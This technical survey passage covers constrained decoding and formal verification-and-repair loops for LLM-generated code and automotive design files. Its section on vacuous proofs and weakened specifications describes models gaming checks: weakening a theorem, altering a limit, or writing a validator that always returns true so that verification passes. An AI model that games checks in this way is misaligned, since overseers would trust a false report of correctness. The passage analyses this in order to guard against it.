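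Suppose `num` is a number and the draft ends with `parseInt(num`. The function `parseInt` needs a string, so the program won't compile if the model closes the call here, although the grammar allows it. But the model could still add `.toString()`, which turns the number into a string. The checker therefore has to test whether a further operation on `num` could produce a string before it rejects the draft.

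To check whether an unfinished expression can still produce the required type, the checker searches a graph whose nodes are types and whose edges are operations. From "number", one edge leads to the type of the function toString, and calling that function leads to "string". Some chains of operations produce ever more complicated types, so the search skips most types that are more complex than both the start and the goal. An automaton tracks other information, such as which variables exist at this point and their types. The checker is sound but incomplete, because every draft it accepts can become a well-typed program, but it also blocks some well-typed programs.

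Mündler and colleagues tested six open models on two collections of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. When the models wrote or translated programs, the method reduced compilation errors by 75% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP. The share of newly written programs that passed their tests rose by only 3.5% in relative terms.

Many of the remaining errors came from programs that the model never finished writing. In one case, CodeLlama 34B tried to sort a number. The checker blocked this, so the model converted the number to a string and then added one string operation after another. *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* notes that such methods set no limit on the length of the completion.

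Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, retested the method with the same six models and found that it usually made programs less correct. At a low temperature, Qwen2.5-32B solved 82.3% of the HumanEval tasks without the constraint and 72.3% with it. The two studies' results probably differ largely because Mündler and colleagues kept every unconstrained program that compiled and used the constraint only to regenerate the others, whereas Biagiola and colleagues compared constrained and unconstrained generation directly.

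Biagiola and colleagues blame the checker's incompleteness. TypeScript lets a function call another function defined later in the program, but the checker blocks such calls, so the model has to continue with text it gives a low probability. Biagiola and colleagues attribute the lost correctness to runs that exceeded the time or token limit, but only 3.5% of Qwen's constrained runs did so in the comparison above. Those runs explain at most about a third of the ten-point drop, so most of the additional failures were programs that finished but were wrong.

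In a separate experiment, constraining generation with a syntax checker that accepted every valid program improved correctness by 2.5% for a 32-billion-parameter model and by up to 54% for a 2-billion-parameter one. An incomplete checker therefore seems safest as a fallback for drafts that fail without it. A checker for R2 would have the same fault as the TypeScript checker if it required an interface to exist before any port could name it.

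### The set of programs a draft could become

Nagy and colleagues' system, ChopChop, keeps one description of all the syntax trees that the draft could still become. A syntax tree represents the structure of a program, so the tree for "1+2" has a sum at the top and two numbers below it. The set of possible trees is usually infinite, but a description that refers to itself can be short, such as "an expression is either a number or an expression plus a number".

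The user writes *pruners*, functions that remove trees breaking a rule. For the rule that a sum may contain only odd numbers, the pruner replaces "any number" in the description with "any number that ends in an odd digit". If at least one tree remains, generation continues. Because pruners work on trees, the user doesn't have to deal with brackets, spaces or token boundaries.

In one test, three small models had to rewrite ten formulas as equivalent ones at five temperatures, for a total of 50 runs per model. Every run failed with no constraint or with only a grammar. With a pruner that removed formulas it could not derive from the original, between 33 and 43 runs per model succeeded. In the test language, a function call is a series of words, so the grammar accepted the sentence "Here is an equivalent refactored version of the program" as a program. The pruner rejects it because the words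 are undefined names. Part of the gap was due to formatting, though. When the prompt asked for the answer in a marked code block, two of the models succeeded 13 times each without any constraint.

A second test used ChopChop's type pruner for TypeScript. On 72 tasks at five temperatures, CodeLlama-13B generated 259 programs that compiled when it ran without constraints, 236 with a grammar constraint and 319 with the type pruner. The tool by Mündler and colleagues reached 347, probably because it covers more of TypeScript.

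Even a perfect monitor would not have prevented one of the failures that Nagy and colleagues describe, in which CodeLlama-7B declared a variable as constant and later wrote a loop that reduces it. The declaration breaks no rule and is common in valid programs, so the pruner detects the conflict only when the loop tries to change the variable. By then the model rarely recovers, and at best it fills the rest of the program with legal but useless text such as comments.

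### A tree with holes and a solver

Sets of trees are poorly suited to describing rules about values. To record that a variable is not zero after a certain test, ChopChop would need a separate symbol for each value the variable could take. AGDecode, by Maghera and colleagues, instead keeps one syntax tree with *holes* where text is missing. It attaches attributes to the tree's nodes, and the attributes at a hole are unknowns. Some attributes pass information down the tree, such as which variables exist at that point, while others pass information up, such as the type of an expression.

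Suppose a draft in a toy language ends with `str foo =`, which declares a string but doesn't yet give its value. The missing value, or hole, must have the type "string". The grammar would accept quoted text, a whole number, a decimal, a variable or a sum, but only quoted text is possible because no variables exist yet and this language can't add strings. AGDecode turns the tree and its rules into logical implications and passes them to Z3, an SMT solver. Z3 looks for a way to fill the holes so that no rule can fail in any run of the program. R4 has the same form when latencies are ranges.

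Maghera and colleagues used AGDecode to check C functions while CodeLlama-13B generated them for 77 tasks. AGDecode's rules excluded three faults: using a pointer that may be null, dividing by zero and reading a variable that has no value yet. In one draft, the model wrote a line that stops the program if the pointer `arr` is null, and later read an array element with `arr[`. When the researchers deleted the null check, AGDecode blocked the bracket because `arr` could then be null.

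The notation affects how easily a model recovers from a blocked token. If the monitor blocks the bracket after `arr`, the model can still write `arr == NULL`, which is a useful test. But C programs can also read through a pointer with `*arr`, where the star comes first. Once the model has written the star, it has to name a pointer already known to be safe. Often there is none, and the draft almost always fails.

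Maghera and colleagues describe individual outputs but do not report how many finished programs were free of the three faults. AGDecode has no model of memory, so it cannot establish that a C program is memory-safe in general.

### Projectional decoding

Design models are graphs rather than trees, because a port in one branch can refer to an interface in another. Chen, Hernández López and Babikian (2026), in *Projectional Decoding*, therefore keep a graph alongside the text. They take the idea from projectional editors, in which an engineer changes the model itself and the text is only one view of it. The graph is a *partial model*: it follows the meta-model but also represents what is still missing. Each node and link has one of four values:

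- **Certain:** the text already contains it.
- **Possible:** later text may add it.
- **Absent:** the rules exclude it.
- **Error:** it violates a rule.

At each step, an ordinary grammar mask first removes the tokens that would break the syntax. The software then works out how each remaining token would change the graph. A possible element may become certain or absent, and new possible elements may appear because the meta-model requires them. If the change would produce an error, the software blocks the token. It then picks one of the tokens still allowed and updates the graph.

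Suppose the braking system's file already defines three interfaces and can't define more. PedalPosition and BrakeForce are sender-receiver interfaces, and SelfTest is a client-server interface. The file also defines the sensor's port PedalOut, which provides PedalPosition, and the connection from PedalOut to the controller's port PedalIn. Another rule requires both ports of a connection to use the same interface. The model is now writing PedalIn, which expects a sender-receiver interface, and the draft ends with "/Interfaces/".

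The connection is certain, and the link from PedalIn to PedalPosition is possible. The link to BrakeForce is absent because of the connection, and the link to SelfTest is absent because R2 excludes that kind of interface. The software then tries the next tokens:

| Next token | Effect on the graph | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Pedal" | The link to PedalPosition remains possible, and becomes certain once the name is complete | Allowed |
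| "Brake" | The text needs the link to BrakeForce, which is absent | Error, blocked |
| "Self" | The text needs the link to SelfTest, which is absent | Error, blocked |
| "Cabin" | The text needs an interface that can't exist | Error, blocked |

In the earlier example, the mask and R2 both accepted BrakeForce. The graph excludes it because it also contains the connection.

This depends on the order of the file. If the connections come last, the model can link PedalIn to either PedalPosition or BrakeForce without causing an immediate error. Suppose it chooses BrakeForce, every port must have a connection, and the design has only its four ports. PedalIn then needs an output that provides BrakeForce. PedalOut provides PedalPosition, and the only other output belongs to the controller itself, so connecting it to PedalIn would create a loop and break R3. The draft has no valid completion, but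 the error appears only when the model reaches the connections, perhaps hundreds of tokens later.

The graph can also represent program behaviour. In an example by Chen and colleagues, a Python variable called `total` must never be negative, and the draft ends with `total +=`. The software blocks `x` followed by a line break, because `x` might be negative. It allows `0` and the start of a call to `max`.

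Their experiment used CLEVR, a dataset of questions about scenes of simple objects. The language model turns each question into a small program, which computes the answer from a description of the scene. The rules resemble R1 to R3: each operation needs the right number of inputs, the inputs must have the right types, and the operations must not form a cycle. Chen and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen3, an open model from 2025, with four examples in the prompt and a temperature of zero.

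| | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys all rules, no constraint | 4.33% | 60.33% | 55.44% |
| Obeys all rules, syntax mask | 48.67% | 61.00% | 58.33% |
| Obeys all rules, semantic check | 73.67% | 79.67% | 73.33% |
| Correct answer, no constraint | 2.33% | 38.67% | 37.67% |
| Correct answer, syntax mask | 28.00% | 37.33% | 36.67% |
| Correct answer, semantic check | 36.00% | 40.00% | 37.33% |

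The semantic check raised the share of valid programs by 15 to 25 percentage points over the syntax mask. Accuracy rose much less, because the check ensures only that a program can run, and many wrong programs can. For the 14B model, validity rose by 15 points and accuracy by less than one, so nearly all the additional valid programs gave wrong answers.

Chen and colleagues suggest that validity stayed below 100% because the model sometimes began programs that had no valid completion. The software then had no token left to allow and stopped with an unfinished program. This would also explain why syntactic validity fell slightly, from 100% under the syntax mask to between 99.00% and 99.67%. Chen and colleagues describe their framework as having "provable guarantees", but an error-free graph shows only that the check has found no violation so far, not that the program can be validly completed.

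### What the checks cost

| Method | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| Mündler and colleagues | Median time per program rose by 39% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP |
| ChopChop | 49 to 564 ms more per token; CodeLlama-13B alone needed 81 ms |
| AGDecode | Median of 1.1 to 2.0 s for each query that confirmed a draft; 22% to 25% of all queries hit the 5 s limit |
| Projectional decoding | 1.1 to 1.5 times the time per token without a constraint |

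These figures come from different tasks and hardware, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Projectional decoding appears to add little overhead partly because the CLEVR language is small. The software has to try every token that passes the grammar mask, and in CLEVR most tokens don't pass. Where a format allows free text, such as the name of a new component, far more tokens would pass.

Mündler and colleagues check only the token just sampled and sample another if it fails. With Gemma 2 2B, the first token sampled at each step passed 99.4% of the time. When they checked the whole vocabulary at each step instead, every task exceeded its five-minute limit.

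In AGDecode, the time per query depended more on how much of the code was still undecided than on the length of the program. For example, after `arr[i`, the index could be the variable `i`, a sum that starts with `i`, or any longer name that starts with that letter. The query was usually easy once the statement was complete. Maghera and colleagues therefore consider it more practical to check at the end of each statement than after every token.

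Changing the language can also reduce the work. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (Li, Rahili and Zhao, 2025) introduces sLua, a simplified version of the scripting language Lua in which a variable's type comes before its value, so the checker has fewer interpretations of the draft to follow. The paper also limits which language features and functions a script may use, to guarantee that it ends and runs without errors, and uses this approach to generate rules for a video game. An engineering project could similarly have the model write an intermediate format that lists connections before ports, which would have prevented the BrakeForce mistake.

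### Backtracking and search

When an error appears long after the choice that caused it, the software has to return to that choice, because blocking the latest token doesn't help. ChopChop's current version goes back only one token, and projectional decoding and AGDecode don't go back at all. In its experiment, AGDecode also accepted tokens when the solver ran out of time, so if a later query failed, any of the unverified tokens could have been the cause.

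*IterGen* (2024) moves back by grammar symbols instead of tokens. In a database query, it can return to the start of a column name and regenerate only that name. In the braking file, it could do the same with an interface reference. *IterGen* improved the generation of database queries by 18.5% on average over existing methods, and the accuracy of chart specifications by 17.8%. To avoid repeating a mistake, it lowers the probability of what the model wrote before, but this can change the first token of the new attempt when the original one may have been correct.

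The software also needs a rule for how often to backtrack. In an example from *AdapTrack* (2025), the model begins a function name with "matrix", which had a probability of 60.46%, but the constraint then blocks the function the model would likely have named. Counting only valid continuations, "matrix" should have had a probability of 0.55%. *AdapTrack* uses rejection sampling to undo the choice often enough to lower its probability to 0.55%, which also corrects the distortion that ordinary masking causes.

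Other systems search more widely. *TreeCoder* (2025) lists beam search, which keeps the few most probable drafts at each step, and Monte Carlo tree search, which tries continuations and returns to the beginnings that led to good results. Chen and colleagues suggest favouring graphs with fewer possible elements, since these leave less to resolve. Any of these searches can run out of time before finding a valid draft.

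*Meta-Ctrl* (2026) generates plans made up of actions and avoids dead ends by working backwards from the valid endings, as the budget-aware masks do. This requires a maximum length, which the evaluation set at 40 actions. One of the 880 tasks needed more. Constrained generation took 20.6 ms per token and unconstrained generation 20.9 ms, but *Meta-Ctrl* also needed about three seconds per task to build its automata. The approach works if an automaton of manageable size can represent everything the rules depend on. For R3, the automaton would have to distinguish the possible patterns of connections, whose number grows exponentially with the number of components.

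### Access to the model and rules still out of reach

All of these methods need the language model's probabilities for the next token, which commercial services generally don't return in full. Chen and colleagues left closed models out of their experiment for this reason. Mündler and colleagues suggest that providers build type checks into their own systems, as some have done for JSON schemas. Providers would find it harder to support a project's own meta-model, since they would have to run the project's rules between tokens. Checks at the ends of statements need less access, because software could request one statement at a time and reject any that fail, if the service can continue from a given draft.

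A partial graph is enough to check R1, R2 and R3, which closely resemble the CLEVR rules. R4 also needs arithmetic along a path, and none of the CLEVR rules that Chen and colleagues name involves that. AGDecode supports arithmetic, but about a quarter of its queries timed out on short C functions. A rule such as "the brakes eventually respond" is harder still to check, because the software would have to reason about every future run of an unfinished program. None of the experiments tested such a rule.

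The experiments also tested only single short programs. Biagiola and colleagues note that existing type checkers of this kind can't handle tasks that span a whole code repository, because they lack features such as user-defined classes. In a vehicle system, the sensor, controller and actuator may each have their own file. The graph would need the latencies from all three files to enforce R4 during generation.

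## Verifying the finished artifact and repairing it

Rules that generation can't enforce have to wait until the artifact is complete. A repair loop then goes through five steps:

1. A program translates the artifact into a form that a verifier accepts, such as a graph for SHACL, formulas for an SMT solver or a state machine for a model checker.
2. The verifier checks the translation.
3. If the check fails, a program traces the failure back to a place in the original artifact.
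4. It turns the failure into an instruction.
5. The language model writes a new version, and the checks run again.

The loop ends when every check passes or it reaches a limit on attempts. The verifier reports on the translation, but the language model has to change the original, so the verifier's findings must be traced back to the original.

### What a failed check reports

Suppose the port PedalIn must have a sender-receiver interface but refers to SelfTest, a client-server interface. A SHACL report identifies the node that failed (PedalIn), the link concerned ("requires"), the value of that link (SelfTest) and the constraint violated. A program can turn this almost directly into an instruction to give PedalIn a sender-receiver interface, but the report doesn't identify which one to use.

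An SMT solver's report is less specific about what to change. For R4, the limit on total latency, the solver might receive four labelled formulas among hundreds about the rest of the car: the sensor takes 10 ms, the controller takes 30, the actuator takes 12, and the three together take at most 50. No values satisfy all of them. The solver can return an *unsatisfiable core*, a subset of the formulas that already contradict one another, which here consists of these four. (A core isn't always as small as possible, so it may include irrelevant formulas.)

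The core narrows the problem to three numbers and a limit. It doesn't show which of these are facts about the hardware and which are design choices, so the instruction has to state which values are fixed. If the latencies are ranges and the solver searches for a violation, a failed check produces example values instead of a core.

For the rule "whenever the driver presses the pedal, the actuator eventually responds", a model checker might return this counterexample:

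1. The controller starts a self-test.
2. The driver presses the pedal, and the sensor sends the new position.
3. The controller discards the message because its self-test mode has no transition for it.
4. The self-test ends, and the controller waits for a message that never comes, because the pedal is no longer moving.

Unlike the other two reports, this shows how the fault arises. But it covers only one run, and a language model may fix only that run, for example by making the sensor repeat its message once. If the repeated message also arrives during the self-test, the fault remains, so the checker has to run again after every repair.

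### ATLAS's two repair routes

ATLAS's validators always check structure first, then references and roles, then numbers and timing. Ma and colleagues locate a structural fault from the automaton states logged during generation, a semantic fault from the path in the SHACL report, and a logical fault from the unsatisfiable core.

Several rules often fail at once, so ATLAS also stores which rules depend on which others and uses this to prioritise repairs. In the braking system, the rule that connected ports use the same interface depends on R2, which requires the interface to exist. If ATLAS repaired the connection first, it could satisfy the rule by pointing both ports at the same missing interface. R2 and R3 (no cycles) don't depend on each other, so ATLAS can repair them in either order.

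ATLAS repairs standard violations by prompting the language model to regenerate the affected file, with the violated constraints listed as hard requirements. For ambiguous cases, it opens the artifact in an editor built from the meta-model, and an expert uses the diagnostics to decide what to change. A core for R4 would often need an expert, since only an engineer can decide whether to buy a faster controller.

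Regenerating a whole file is simpler than editing one element, but the model may damage parts that were correct. Ma and colleagues aim to automate the routine 80% of the work and leave 20% to experts. They do not seem to tabulate how often a repair succeeds, how many attempts it takes or how often it introduces a new fault, so their results give a project little basis for choosing a limit on attempts.

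### How FORGE turns Java into proof obligations

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured a repair loop in more detail, although for programs rather than AUTOSAR files. Their system, FORGE, generates Java controllers for safety-critical machines. They chose Java because language models are trained on far more Java than any verification language, and because engineers can then read the generated code without reading a formal model.

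Claude Opus 4.8 writes the program in stages. It sets out the classes, writes a skeleton that compiles, fills in the sensors and actuators, and then writes the controller. Finally, it lists any defaults it invented and any requirements it found ambiguous. A developer can review each stage before the next begins.

The model may use only a restricted form of Java, because the next program recognises a controller by its shape. The controller must consist of nested if-statements, with the current mode on the outside and the possible transitions on the inside, in order of priority. For the braking system, it might look like this:

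```
if (mode == Mode.IDLE) {
  if (pedalPressed) { mode = Mode.BRAKING; }
} else if (mode == Mode.BRAKING) {
  if (signalLost) { mode = Mode.FAULT; }
  else if (pedalReleased) { mode = Mode.IDLE; }
} else if (mode == Mode.FAULT) {
}
```

Three preliminary checks test whether the code compiles, whether every requirement has some matching code, and whether the code obeys the restrictions. Model transformations then turn the Java into a state machine. Here it would have three modes and three transitions, such as "from BRAKING, if the signal is lost, go to FAULT". The transformations also write the input for three verifiers:

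- **Dafny**, a programming language with built-in deductive verification, checks a contract for each transition.
- **FDR4**, a model checker, reads the state machine in CSP, a notation for processes that communicate through events. It searches for *deadlock*, where no further event is possible, and *divergence*, an endless series of internal steps.
- **Isabelle**, a proof assistant, has to prove that every state has an operation available and that certain invariants hold.

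The braking example fails in Dafny. One contract requires that if the driver has released the pedal, the next mode is IDLE. But if the sensor signal is lost at the same moment, the earlier branch applies and the next mode is FAULT. According to Wei and colleagues, the most common Dafny failure is a contract that a higher-priority branch can break. FORGE maps the failure back to the lines of Java and writes an instruction to make the two cases distinct. Here, the model could add "and the signal is present" to the second condition.

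That repair only makes explicit the priority that the order of the branches already gave the lost signal. The contract now holds, and the controller behaves as it did before. A failed check can therefore mean either that the program is wrong or that the derived contract left something out.

Each failure record contains the verifier's original output, the suggested fix and the lines concerned, and the model receives these records for its next attempt. *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes RADIANT, a related system that has the language model generate the state machine itself and uses FDR counterexamples to repair it, up to a set number of retries.

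### FORGE's experiments

Wei and colleagues tested FORGE on three published designs. SRanger is a small ground robot that turns away from obstacles. The Last Response Engine is a safety controller that can override the operator of an underwater vehicle. The Chemical Detector is a robot that searches for gas leaks, and its two controllers run in parallel.

| | SRanger | Last Response Engine | Chemical Detector |
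|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 23 | 51 | 81 |
| Lines of Java | 221 | 613 | 618 |
| Single passes that verified | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Full loops that verified | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Iterations needed | 2 | 2 to 3 | 2 to 3 |
| Loops without verifier feedback that verified | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Of the 15 full loops, 12 took two iterations and the other three took three. No repair caused a previously passing check to fail. The checks took about two to 15 minutes per run, excluding the model's writing time. In the slow runs, Isabelle searched almost to its time limit for a proof that didn't exist. In the runs for which Wei and colleagues recorded token use, the model produced roughly 250,000 to 500,000 output tokens per run.

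The 0 of 30 result for single passes is weak evidence of how often the first drafts would have been dangerous. All ten SRanger drafts contained a name clash with the reserved word "clock", and all ten Chemical Detector drafts failed to compile, which an ordinary compiler would have reported. The Last Response Engine is the better test because nine of its ten drafts compiled, and Dafny was the first check to fail in seven.

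The single passes also seem to have started worse than the loops. None of the Chemical Detector's five loops recorded a compilation failure in its first iteration. In one of them, all three verifiers passed the first draft and the second iteration was needed only for a preliminary check, so verifier feedback can have mattered in at most 14 of the 15 loops.

To isolate the verifiers' contribution, Wei and colleagues ran 15 more loops in which the model received only the compilation and extraction reports. Each loop stopped once those checks passed, and every resulting program failed at least one verifier. This is good evidence that code which compiles and fits the required shape usually still fails verification. It is weaker evidence that the content of the verifiers' feedback matters, because these loops stopped after one or two iterations, while the full loops ran for two or three. For a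 closer comparison, they could have told the model only that verification had failed and let it try again.

The evaluation used one language model and controllers of a single type, with five loops for each. Newer models may need fewer iterations. FORGE does not support programs with shared data between parallel controllers or programs with continuous physical behaviour.

### The defects each verifier missed

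Wei and colleagues list which verifier finds which kind of fault:

| Fault | Dafny | FDR4 | Isabelle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A transition breaks its contract | Finds | Misses | Misses |
| A mode offers no event | Misses | Finds | Misses |
| Internal steps repeat forever | Misses | Finds | Misses |
| A state has no operation that covers it | Misses | Misses | Finds |
| An update breaks an invariant | Misses | Misses | Finds |

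In the Chemical Detector, for example, the gas-analysis controller has a final mode whose block of code was empty, like FAULT above. Dafny had nothing to check, because there was no transition and so no contract. FDR4 also accepted it, perhaps because the other controller could still act, so the whole system was not stuck. Isabelle needs an operation for every state, and its proof failed on the final mode.

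In the loops without verifier feedback, six of the 15 final programs failed only the Dafny check and two failed only the Isabelle check. Without Dafny, those six faulty programs would have counted as verified. Every program that passed both Dafny and Isabelle also passed FDR4, so FDR4 did not change any final verdict in this sample, although it is the only one of the three that checks for divergence.

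The final mode also shows a risk of automatic repair. The model had to change the program to complete the proof, even though Wei and colleagues call the original behaviour harmless. FORGE's instruction was to add an idle transition that keeps the controller where it is on each clock tick.

In the braking controller, the same instruction would add a transition from FAULT back to itself on every tick. The controller would then be free of deadlock even though it could never brake again after a fault. If a requirement lets the driver reset a fault, the correct repair is to add the missing reset transition, but the deadlock proof would also succeed with the self-loop.

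### How far the proofs express the requirements

The Chemical Detector has 81 requirements, while its proofs cover eight methods in Dafny and nine lemmas in Isabelle, plus the absence of deadlock and divergence. One lemma can cover several requirements, and many requirements only define constants or data types, so having fewer proofs than requirements isn't a fault in itself. The larger concern is that FORGE's transformations derive the proof obligations from the generated Java, so a mistake in the Java can also appear in the contract.

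Suppose a requirement states that the controller must enter FAULT when the sensor signal is lost, but the model writes IDLE. FORGE extracts a transition from BRAKING to IDLE and writes a contract that requires IDLE. Dafny compares the transition with the contract and finds that they agree.

| Mistake in the Java | Do the derived checks find it? |
|---|---|
| A lost signal leads to IDLE instead of FAULT | No, the contract also requires IDLE |
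| The pedal counts as pressed at 50% of its travel instead of 5% | No, the contract uses the same condition |
| An earlier branch overrides a later one | Yes, if the later contract doesn't allow for it |
| A mode has no way out | Yes, but an idle loop removes the failure |

Requirements influence the result through the prompts and through a check that each requirement has matching code. The check uses a record of these matches, which Claude writes along with the program. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the check finds missing implementations but not incorrect ones. For example, it passes if the record links the requirement "enter FAULT when the signal is lost" to a branch that goes to IDLE.

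The proofs therefore establish that the controller is internally consistent and free of some general faults. Those properties are useful, and engineers often get them wrong. Wei and colleagues compare FORGE to the traditional division of labour, but it only partly fits. Traditionally, an engineer writes the specification and tools verify the program against it. In FORGE, the engineer writes requirements in English, and most of the formal specification comes from the program under test.

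An engineer could close much of this gap by writing the important contracts separately. For the braking controller, one line would be enough to require that the next mode is FAULT if the signal is lost in BRAKING. Dafny would then reject the version that goes to IDLE, whatever the transformations had extracted from it. The contract would need the same care as any other formalised rule, since a person can also mistranslate a requirement.

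A pass in FDR4 is also limited to the values in the range chosen for each variable, which must be finite. Wei and colleagues set the range of boolean-like variables to 0 and 1. Whether the extracted state machine means the same as the Java is a separate question about how far a project can trust the transformations.

### Vacuous proofs and weakened specifications

A proof is *vacuous* if it succeeds only because the stated property was trivial. For example, if the braking force can never be negative, the rule "if the braking force is negative, the total latency is at most 50 ms" holds for every design, so the verifier's correct answer gives no information about latency.

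FORGE had this problem at first because its templates for Dafny and Isabelle produced invariants that were just "true", so the first draft would have counted as a success immediately. Wei and colleagues rewrote the templates and added an audit that flags an Isabelle invariant of "True", or a Dafny invariant of "true" with no active behavioural contract. The audit flagged nothing in any of the loops.

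A clean audit rules out those two patterns and little else. An invariant such as "the mode is equal to itself" would pass. A stronger test is to use a solver to check whether the conditions of a rule can ever hold, which would expose the rule about negative force. Another is to break the program deliberately, for instance by making a lost signal lead to IDLE, and see whether the proof fails. In FORGE, an engineer would first have to freeze the contracts, because the altered Java would otherwise produce altered contracts.

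Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that proofs suit language models well because a proof checker rejects any invalid proof, so it doesn't matter if the model hallucinates. That holds as long as someone other than the model sets the statement to be proved. If the model can edit the statement too, it can end the loop by changing R4's limit from 50 ms to 60 ms, which is easier than making the controller faster.

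*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that an agent rewarded for completing a proof has a reason to weaken the statement instead of finding the bug. Its example comes from FaithformBench, a 2026 benchmark in which researchers gave a language model the false step "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51" to translate into Lean. The correct value is 45. The model declared x to be a natural number, and since no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, the premise is impossible and the false claim becomes provable. The researchers found such silent corrections in all the specially trained translators they tested. The problem was worst in the models that translated correct statements best.

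Tolmach and Klaus also cite work in which formal output passed checks without matching its source. One agent got 89.5% of its graduate-level mathematical statements to compile in Lean, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. Another team asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a database that uses the Raft protocol to keep copies of its data in agreement. The result passed every check, but it was essentially the model from the original Raft paper and had little to do with Etcd. Across leading language models, such specifications scored close to 100% on syntax but about 46% on conformance to the real code.

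These findings, like the earlier results on translating requirements into OCL and LTL, are only indirect evidence about repair loops. As Tolmach and Klaus describe them, the studies compare a finished translation with its source and do not record whether a model weakens a statement after a proof has failed. The incentive to do so is clear enough to guard against, but its effect is uncertain.

In FORGE, fixed templates generate the obligations, so the model can't delete a contract directly, but it could still remove one by deleting the Java branch that produces it. ATLAS gives a model a more direct way to avoid a check, because its validators may also be Java or Python scripts that a language model writes under constrained decoding. The constraint stops the script from calling functions that don't exist, but it doesn't stop the model from writing a script that always returns "true".

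The strongest protection is to separate writing the specification from satisfying it. In *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), a system from Google DeepMind, people guide an agent that writes the specification. Other agents then search for proofs, and the system accepts a proof only if Lean checks it against the approved specification. Theorem's *lf-lean*, like FORGE, uses a program to derive the specification from source code. Its model has to translate existing code from the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq) into Lean, and the program uses the original code, which the model can't change, to derive a theorem that any valid translation must satisfy.

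Even a genuine theorem may cover less than its readers assume. *log who watches the watchers* examines a compression library verified in Lean. One of the library's main theorems states that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. Two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy that theorem alone. The theorem also does not cover how the decompressor handles a damaged file. A Claude agent ran 105 million random tests against the library, and one of the faults it found was in the archive parser, which nobody had verified.

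### Proofs for 123 open-source libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem applied proof to existing software on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The properties came from the libraries' *fuzz tests*, programs that feed random inputs into a library and check for crashes. A proof covers every possible input rather than the millions that a fuzz test can try.

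EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that, for 239 entry points, the program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq's small trusted core checked them. The work took a few weeks.

The proofs apply to a mathematical model of the machine that assumes a RISC-V processor, a fixed amount of memory, a particular description of Linux and a single-threaded program. Faults could remain outside the tested entry points or arise from multiple threads or defective hardware. Claude also couldn't prove every target, and it had to repair some programs before their proofs succeeded.

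Those repairs were valuable in themselves. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports hundreds of bugs that years of fuzz testing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used XML parser. Here, a failed proof is as informative as a successful one, provided that the model repairs the program and does not change the property being proved.

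The project ties its proof to the product more closely than FORGE does, because the proof is about the compiled file itself rather than an extracted state machine. The property also comes from an independent source, since developers wrote the fuzz tests before Claude attempted any proof. But "does not crash" is a weak property. A parser that returns the wrong value for every input would pass unless the fuzz test also checked the value.

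Claude also proved a few properties that were more substantive. For example, according to OpenNET, it proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression algorithm follows the published standard, RFC 1950. This kind of proof is closer to what a regulated project needs, and it was possible because a precise standard already existed.

The effort required for verification has changed greatly. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the earlier verification of seL4, a small operating system kernel, at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (Smith, 2026) reports about 180 million lines for the 123 libraries. The two efforts aren't equivalent, because the seL4 proof shows that the kernel does exactly what its specification states, which is far more than showing that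 it doesn't crash. Line counts are also a poor measure of difficulty, since machine-written proofs can be long and repetitive. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction.

*Finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports that engineers at the blockchain company Category spent four person-weeks in July 2025 proving by hand that any transaction their system accepts can pay its fees. They now think agents could do more than 95% of that proof automatically, but they have not repeated the work to check this estimate.

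Later projects target more common processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof covering a complete Linux program on x86, the usual processor type in desktop computers and servers. *AlphaProof Code* works on AArch64, the 64-bit ARM instruction set. Chaudhuri and colleagues used it to prove security properties of the software behind the messaging app Signal, including that the two parties authenticate each other. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. Lean checks those lines, so nobody has to read them, but the result also depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that a reviewer has to trust or examine.

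## Consistency across a system of many files and components

A vehicle's software description is spread over dozens of files, which can contradict one another even when each is correct on its own. Ma and colleagues tested ATLAS on this problem by generating 20 AUTOSAR systems with 284 files in total. The simplest were chains of three or four components, such as a sensor, a processor and an actuator. The most complex had eight to ten components with links in both directions, for tasks such as automated driving.

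### ATLAS's test on 20 AUTOSAR systems

GPT-5 first wrote a *blueprint*, a JSON file that lists the components, their dependencies, the files to create and the interfaces they share. It then wrote the files one by one, with the blueprint in its prompt. The blueprint settles the names in advance, so a port can refer to an interface that GPT-5 has not written yet. In both phases, the provider's constrained decoding enforced a JSON schema. A conventional program then turned the component JSON into ARXML.

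| | Simple | Middle | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Components | 27 | 45 | 54 |
| Layout | Chain | Branching tree | Mesh |
| Files | 52 | 108 | 124 |
| Files that passed the XSD check | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| References that resolved | 605 of 605 | 1,744 of 1,754 | 1,936 of 2,086 |
| SHACL passes | 2 of 57 | 16 of 113 | 6 of 63 |
| Systems that passed SHACL and SMT checks | 0 | 0 | 0 |

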